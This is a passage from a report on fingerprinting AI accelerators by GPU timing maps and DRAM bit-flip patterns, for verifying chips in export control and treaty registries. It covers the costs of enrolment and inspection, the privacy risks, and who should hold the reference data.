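A GPU can also be recognised by how long its SMs wait for data. Alpay and Alpay use a program that an ordinary cloud customer can run to measure the delay between each SM and different parts of the memory system, which varies because some connections inside the chip are longer than others. They combine a summary of the resulting delay map with evidence of the GPU's location in a "topology certificate", which a verifier can check without having a GPU.

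The tests covered five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, a consumer RTX 5090 and a workstation RTX PRO 6000. The RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours while the program took 358 snapshots of the GPU's map. The correlation between the first snapshot and every later one was above 0.999, where 1 means two maps have exactly the same pattern.

The identity test was much less informative. It distinguished the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with 170 and 188 SMs, so counting the SMs would have been enough. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model.

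The map differed between the three data-centre GPU models tested. The H200's SMs formed two groups of 66 and the B200's formed two groups of 74, with a delay of about 30 clock cycles for crossing between groups. The V100 showed no such split. A customer could use this to catch a provider that bills for a B200 but supplies an older GPU, but not one that swaps one B200 for another. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method with the same limit. It uses small differences in how GPU models round numbers, and all cards of one model round the same way.

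*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), a companion study, compared two cards of the same model. It measured delays to the L2 cache, a fast memory on the processor that all SMs share. The two L40s had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between their delay maps was only 0.63. After allowing for the difference in averages, the delay for the same SM differed by up to 37.7 cycles between cards, while repeated measurements on one card varied by less than 0.01 cycles. A classifier distinguished the two cards every time.

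This is good evidence that two L40s can differ, but it covers only one pair. The cards were also in different machines with different drivers, though such a large gap seems more likely to come from the hardware.

Alpay and Başaran think that the maps differ partly because different cards have different SMs disabled. The L40's chip has 144 SMs, of which NVIDIA enables 142. If this were the only cause, there would be at most 10,296 different maps, one for each way to choose two SMs out of 144, and in a group of about 120 cards two would probably have the same map. Manufacturing variation presumably makes many more maps possible, but showing this would require measuring many more cards.

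The map also stayed almost unchanged during an hour at full load, although some of its finer detail depended on the workload. A classifier trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right 8.5% of the time when the card was under load. Training it under load raised that to 91.4%. A verifier should therefore either use each SM's average delay or measure the card under the same load every time.

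### How do they compare with DRAM fingerprints?

The table compares the largest same-model tests of the two processor methods with FP-Rowhammer, the DRAM method that Venugopalan and colleagues tested on desktop memory.

| | FP-Rowhammer | Counter race | Delay map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 98 DDR4 modules in six sets, the largest with 36 | 24 H200s | Two L40s |
| Data-centre accelerators? | No | Yes | Yes |
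| Result | 97.06% recall, no false matches | 98.8% accuracy from one run, 100% from the better of two | 100% accuracy |
| Longest stability test | Ten days, on ten modules | None | One hour on an L40, six hours on an RTX 5090 |
| Depends on a memory fault? | Yes | No | No |
| Part identified | Memory | Processor | Processor |

The percentages do not show that the processor methods are more accurate. FP-Rowhammer could reject every candidate, so a poor match counted as a miss, whereas the other two systems only had to pick the most likely GPU from a known group. Li and Merchant give a similar warning in their survey of PUFs because the studies they compare used different test conditions.

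The evidence for stability is stronger for DRAM fingerprints than for processor fingerprints. FP-Rowhammer tested DRAM fingerprints across restarts, several days of use and a wide range of air temperatures, though re-seating a module often stopped its fingerprint from matching. The processor methods have not been tested comparably on data-centre GPUs, and DrawnApart's results after a restart are a reason for caution.

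Processor fingerprints have a clear advantage in that they can work on GPUs where Rowhammer tests found no bit flips. *GPUThor* found none on an L40, and *GPUHammer* found none on an A100, but Alpay and Başaran still distinguished two L40s with ECC on. ECC hides bit flips, but it doesn't stop a verifier from measuring delays or running a race.

Manufacturers also have less reason to remove small speed differences than to prevent Rowhammer, but browser makers may want to hide them to protect privacy. Laor and colleagues suggest that graphics software could assign tasks to parts of the GPU at random. They also simulated less precise timers, which reduced accuracy among the 23 Intel computers from 63.5% to 31.3%. An operator who controls an accelerator's software might try something similar to avoid recognition.

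A processor fingerprint is also more useful after a repair, since it should stay the same when the GDDR6 chips are replaced but change when the processor is replaced. A memory repair might still affect a delay map, because the parts of the L2 cache are connected to the memory controllers, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Using several fingerprints with a device key

A fingerprint could supplement the device key instead of replacing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends generating the key inside the chip's protected area, so that no copy exists elsewhere. It also warns that this area's current physical security isn't designed to withstand an untrusted operator. A fingerprint could help expose a copied key, and the key would distinguish chips if their fingerprints turned out not to be unique.

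In a combined check, the verifier would send a fresh challenge, and the accelerator would measure the fingerprint and sign the result. Someone who had copied the key and no longer had the accelerator could sign an answer but would not know the correct one. This works only if the answers are hard to predict, which Tee and Happel have not yet established.

The fingerprint would only have to confirm that the chip is the one the key belongs to, so even a false match rate of 1% could be good enough. If an operator used a copied key with another H200, the check would fail 99 times out of 100. The operator could test H200s until one passed, but would need about 100 on average, and a new challenge might expose the substitute.

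Adding a memory fingerprint would provide further evidence about accelerators whose memory produces a usable pattern. The memory and the processor are separate chips, so accidental matches are more likely to be independent than matches between two memory chips from one batch. But requiring both to match would reject more legitimate accelerators. If recall is 98.8% for the processor and 97.06% for the memory, and the errors are independent, about 410 of 10,000 legitimate accelerators would fail, compared with 120 for the processor alone.

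It would be better to use a disagreement to decide what to investigate:

| Key | Processor fingerprint | Memory fingerprint | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Matches | Matches | The enrolled accelerator |
| Valid | Matches | Does not match | A memory repair, a change in temperature or ECC |
| Valid | Does not match | Matches | An unstable processor fingerprint, or a new processor with a copied key |
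| Valid | Does not match | Does not match | A copied key on other hardware, or a change that affected both fingerprints |

For an H200, which uses HBM, the memory column would be empty for now, but a second processor fingerprint could take its place. One candidate is the start-up contents of SRAM. Van Aubel and colleagues read almost all of the shared memory in GTX 295 GPUs and found a similar pattern each time they switched a GPU off and on again, while another GPU had a different pattern. Another candidate is G-PUF, which runs the GPU faster than normal to cause errors in its calculations. It is the only design in Li and Merchant's survey that uses such errors. About 10% of the bits differed between measurements of the same GPU, compared with about 56% between different GPUs.

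Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting methods and keeping some in reserve, so that an adversary who has defeated the known ones could still face a new one. The verifier would have to enrol every accelerator with the reserve methods before sale. The methods should also measure different physical effects, because one driver update could disrupt every method that depends on the timing of the same SMs.

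## What would a fingerprint registry require in practice?

A fingerprint registry would need someone trustworthy to measure every accelerator when it is new and again after any major repair. Each measurement takes seconds or minutes, so most of the work would be keeping the records accurate and finding out why a genuine accelerator fails to match. No such registry appears to exist. Nobody has published a bit-flip fingerprint from a GPU, so the only available measurement times and error rates come from other hardware, mainly DDR4 memory in desktop computers and cloud servers.

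### Enrolment

The best moment to enrol an accelerator is when its manufacturer first runs the finished product. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, which makes new ones comparatively easy to track. But processors leave these facilities without memory attached, so a memory fingerprint can only be taken later, once the memory has been added. The first buyer could instead enrol the accelerator on delivery, in the machine where it will run, but someone could have swapped it in transit.

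Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. At three minutes per region, measuring one memory region on each accelerator would take about 18 test stations running day and night for the whole quarter. Measuring 50 regions on each, enough for one remote check of the kind described earlier, would take about 900 stations.

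A registry has to record the memory region, hammering method, temperature, processor speed and ECC setting along with each bit-flip pattern, so that a later verifier can repeat the measurement. The method matters because Venugopalan and colleagues needed 11 hammering methods to produce flips on all 98 of their DDR4 modules, and a method that worked on one manufacturer's modules did not work on another's. A registry would therefore need specialists to develop methods for each new kind of memory, and would have to keep each method usable for as long as any accelerator enrolled with that method remained in service.

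A registry would need little storage. At about 1.7 kilobytes per region, the records of 20 million accelerators with 1,000 regions each would take up about 34 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

### Later checks and disputed matches

A verifier can save time by checking a sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, in which inspectors choose chips at random by their unique identifiers. If an operator has secretly sold m of its N accelerators, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about

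1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

If 100 of 10,000 accelerators are missing, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are missing, the sample has to be about 2,600 for the same chance.

Some genuine accelerators in the sample will fail too, about nine out of 300 at FP-Rowhammer's best recall, so a single failure can't count as proof of smuggling. The verifier should first repeat the measurement under the recorded conditions, then check for repairs, test the device key and measure other regions. If the accelerator still doesn't match, a laboratory could examine it, and the owner should be able to ask for a second opinion.

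Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define an owner's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a refusal conceals something.

### Repair, resale and scrapping

The manufacturer's repair centre is the obvious place to take a new reference after a memory repair, since it knows which parts it replaced. The registry should also keep the old reference, because the removed memory could be reused on another card.

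A sale changes a chip's recorded owner but not its fingerprint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip. If someone diverts a chip, its latest recorded holder is held responsible. A buyer would therefore have good reason to check the fingerprint before accepting delivery, because the buyer would be responsible for any mismatch found after the sale.

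An operator could report an accelerator as scrapped and then sell it abroad. If the registry had deleted the record, it would have no fingerprint to compare with the accelerator's later, so it would be safer to mark the record as closed and keep it. An accelerator that no longer works can't produce a fingerprint, so the registry would also need evidence that the processor was destroyed, such as a certificate from an approved recycler.

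### Accelerators sold before enrolment

Millions of accelerators are already in use, and nobody has enrolled their memory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this figure counts deliveries and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements probably make little difference.

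The number of chips in December 2026 is certainly higher. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues of the New York Times reported in August that it was expected to double about every nine months, to 200 million by the end of 2028, but elsewhere their article gives the 200 million in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which one powerful new chip counts as several H100s. Total computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful. The current number is therefore probably between 20 million and 50 million.

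Owners could enrol these accelerators where they are installed, and a few companies could enrol most of them. Satariano and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta control about 80% of the world's AI computing power. But their accelerators are also among the least likely to have been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and whoever has those is unlikely to enrol them voluntarily.

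Late enrolment would also leave an accelerator's earlier history out of the registry. The record would start with whatever serial number and owner the operator reported, so investigators could trace the first buyer only if the manufacturer's sales records identified them. For years, an accelerator might have no fingerprint on file simply because it was made before enrolment became compulsory. Models launched after that date would be the exception, since every genuine unit should have a record.

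The share of computing power that predated enrolment would shrink if the industry kept growing. If total computing power doubled every nine months and owners retired nothing, that share would fall to 25% after a year and a half and about 6% after three years.

### Who runs the measurement?

| Setting | Who runs the measurement | Access needed | Whose cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider checks its own fleet | The provider's staff | Control of the machine between customers | Perhaps the manufacturer's |
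| An inspector visits | The inspector | An idle machine, with permission to restart it and change settings | The operator's |
| A regulator checks remotely | The operator, or protected hardware on the accelerator | A network connection | The operator's and probably the manufacturer's |

A cloud provider has the easiest task. It can measure an accelerator between customers, and it has its own records of temperature and repairs. It also knows the serial numbers and can check device keys, so a memory fingerprint would mainly help it notice that a thief or a careless repairer had swapped parts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing they use, so even for the best-known AI developers, the cloud provider is usually the company able to measure the accelerators.

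An inspector needs the operator to stop customers' work and hand over the machine. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying limits on large training runs, describes an inspection that begins by comparing a chip's serial number with the one the inspector requested. The inspection could take place in the data centre or at a neutral site, since the chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. The inspector could measure the chip's fingerprint after checking the serial number.

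Avellar and Grunewald propose having owners send selected chips to American diplomatic and commercial posts. The posts would need secure storage, standard intake procedures and staff trained to identify chips and spot swapped serial numbers. Sending chips may be cheaper for owners than hosting inspectors. But to check memory fingerprints, each post would also need a working server for every chip model, with suitable power and cooling, and moving a chip to a different server might affect whether its fingerprint matches.

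A remote check avoids travel, but the operator has to interrupt its own work, set the right conditions and run the program. The operator could also send back a recording instead of a new measurement, so remote checks require the most from the manufacturer, which would have to build hardware that protects the measurement.

### A precedent in Amazon's data centres

Tian and colleagues came closest to a working fleet check when they recognised rented FPGA cards by letting 512 kilobytes of each card's DDR4 memory decay for two minutes. The table gives the results and cost for each type of server.

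| Cards per server | Rentals | Cards measured | Different servers found | Different cards | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 | $3.47 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 6 | 12 | $8.91 |
| 8 | 60 | 480 | 8 | 64 | $83.16 |

The 660 measurements cost about $96, or 14 cents each, at the discounted rates Amazon charges for servers it can take back at any moment. No card appeared in more than one type of server. Because the same eight cards always appeared together in a server, measuring one memory module on one card was enough to recognise all eight.

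Unlike the researchers, Amazon knows which card is which, so it could repeat the experiment and calculate the recall directly.

### Machine time for 10,000 accelerators

The table shows the estimated machine time needed to check one memory region on each of 10,000 accelerators once. It is only an illustration, because it applies results from DDR4 memory in desktops and, in the last row, on Amazon's FPGA cards.

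| Method | Time per accelerator | Total machine time | Genuine accelerators not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP-Rowhammer, fastest version | 4.54 seconds | 13 hours | About 1,600 |
| FP-Rowhammer, middle version | 9.92 seconds | 28 hours | About 1,500 |
| FP-Rowhammer, slowest version | Almost 3 minutes | Almost 500 hours | About 294 |
| Decay | 2 minutes | 333 hours | Not reported |

The verifier could save time by running the fastest version on all 10,000 accelerators and the slowest only on the 1,600 or so that failed, which would take about 93 hours in total. If the two versions failed independently, only about 50 genuine accelerators would remain unrecognised. The registry would need a reference for each version.

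These times assume that the verifier can return to the enrolled region. A program that cannot do so might have to measure 64 regions to be confident of including an enrolled one. The slowest version would then take nearly three hours per accelerator, or about 28,000 hours for the whole site.

Many accelerators can be measured at once, so even 500 hours of machine time could fit into a day. The interruption would probably take up more machine time than the measurement itself. If each accelerator is out of service for half an hour while staff stop its work, restart it with ECC off, measure it and restart it again, the total is 5,000 accelerator-hours, ten times the total for the slowest measurement.

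Venugopalan and colleagues saw occasional crashes during their tests, which is another reason to move work off the machines first. They give no crash rate, but considered the risk serious enough to keep their tests in the laboratory. If one measurement in 1,000 caused a crash, checking 10,000 accelerators would crash about ten. That would matter little if the machines were idle, but could destroy days of work if they were busy. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that operating systems could reserve some memory for fingerprinting, well away from anything important.

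They also advise using Rowhammer sparingly, to limit wear on the memory, and relying on other identifiers for routine cases. A registry could do the same by checking serial numbers and device keys on every accelerator and measuring memory only in random samples and disputes.

### Tracking machines and their users

The same measurement could let software makers track people against their wishes. Venugopalan and colleagues warn that the makers of different apps could compare fingerprints to recognise the same computer. Users can reset an advertising identifier or refuse to share it, but they can't reset a fingerprint that comes from their memory chips. A program could measure only a few memory regions per session and link the measurements later as they began to overlap.

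Cloud customers could learn things that providers prefer to hide. In the Amazon study, the chance of a customer getting the same server again was often 25% to 30% for one-card and two-card servers, and about 10% for eight-card servers. Knowing this could help an attacker who wants to use a card immediately after a particular victim, because earlier research had shown that leftover heat can carry information from one user to the next. Tian and colleagues also measured one card for about three days and found that the amount of decay followed the temperature, which could reveal when a data centre was busy.

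They propose that Amazon clear the memory whenever refresh stops, forbid customers from switching off ECC, and shuffle the order of the cards. These defences would also stop honest customers from checking which machine they had rented, and they would not end all tracking. *PhasePrint*, a later study, distinguished 300 of Amazon's FPGAs in four regions with more than 99% accuracy by using timing errors in the chips rather than the DRAM.

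### Who should hold the references?

A central registry would be a valuable target for attackers. Anyone who obtained the reference fingerprints and the owners' names could identify a company's machines by running a program on them, and might work out how many it has or which cloud provider it uses. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power with whoever runs it.

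A cloud provider that checks only its own fleet can keep its reference patterns private. For export control, the simplest arrangement would be to split the data. The regulator would hold serial numbers, owners and locations, as in the registry that Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run, while a separate body would hold the memory patterns under code numbers. An inspector would submit a new measurement with a claimed code number and be told only whether they match. This way, the body holding the patterns would not know who owned the accelerator, and the regulator would never see the pattern.

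Searching the whole registry for an unlabelled accelerator is more intrusive and should require special permission. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, and the same rule could apply to these searches.

The manufacturer is a natural choice to keep the registry because it takes the first measurement and already holds the device-key records. But it also sells the accelerators, so it may have little incentive to find out whether customers have diverted them. Under a treaty, a rival state would have little reason to trust references held by an American company or agency, which could alter a record to support a false accusation. Both sides could witness enrolment and keep a digital seal for each record, a short code calculated from its contents that would change if anyone edited them. Each side could then detect tampering without holding a copy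 of the patterns.
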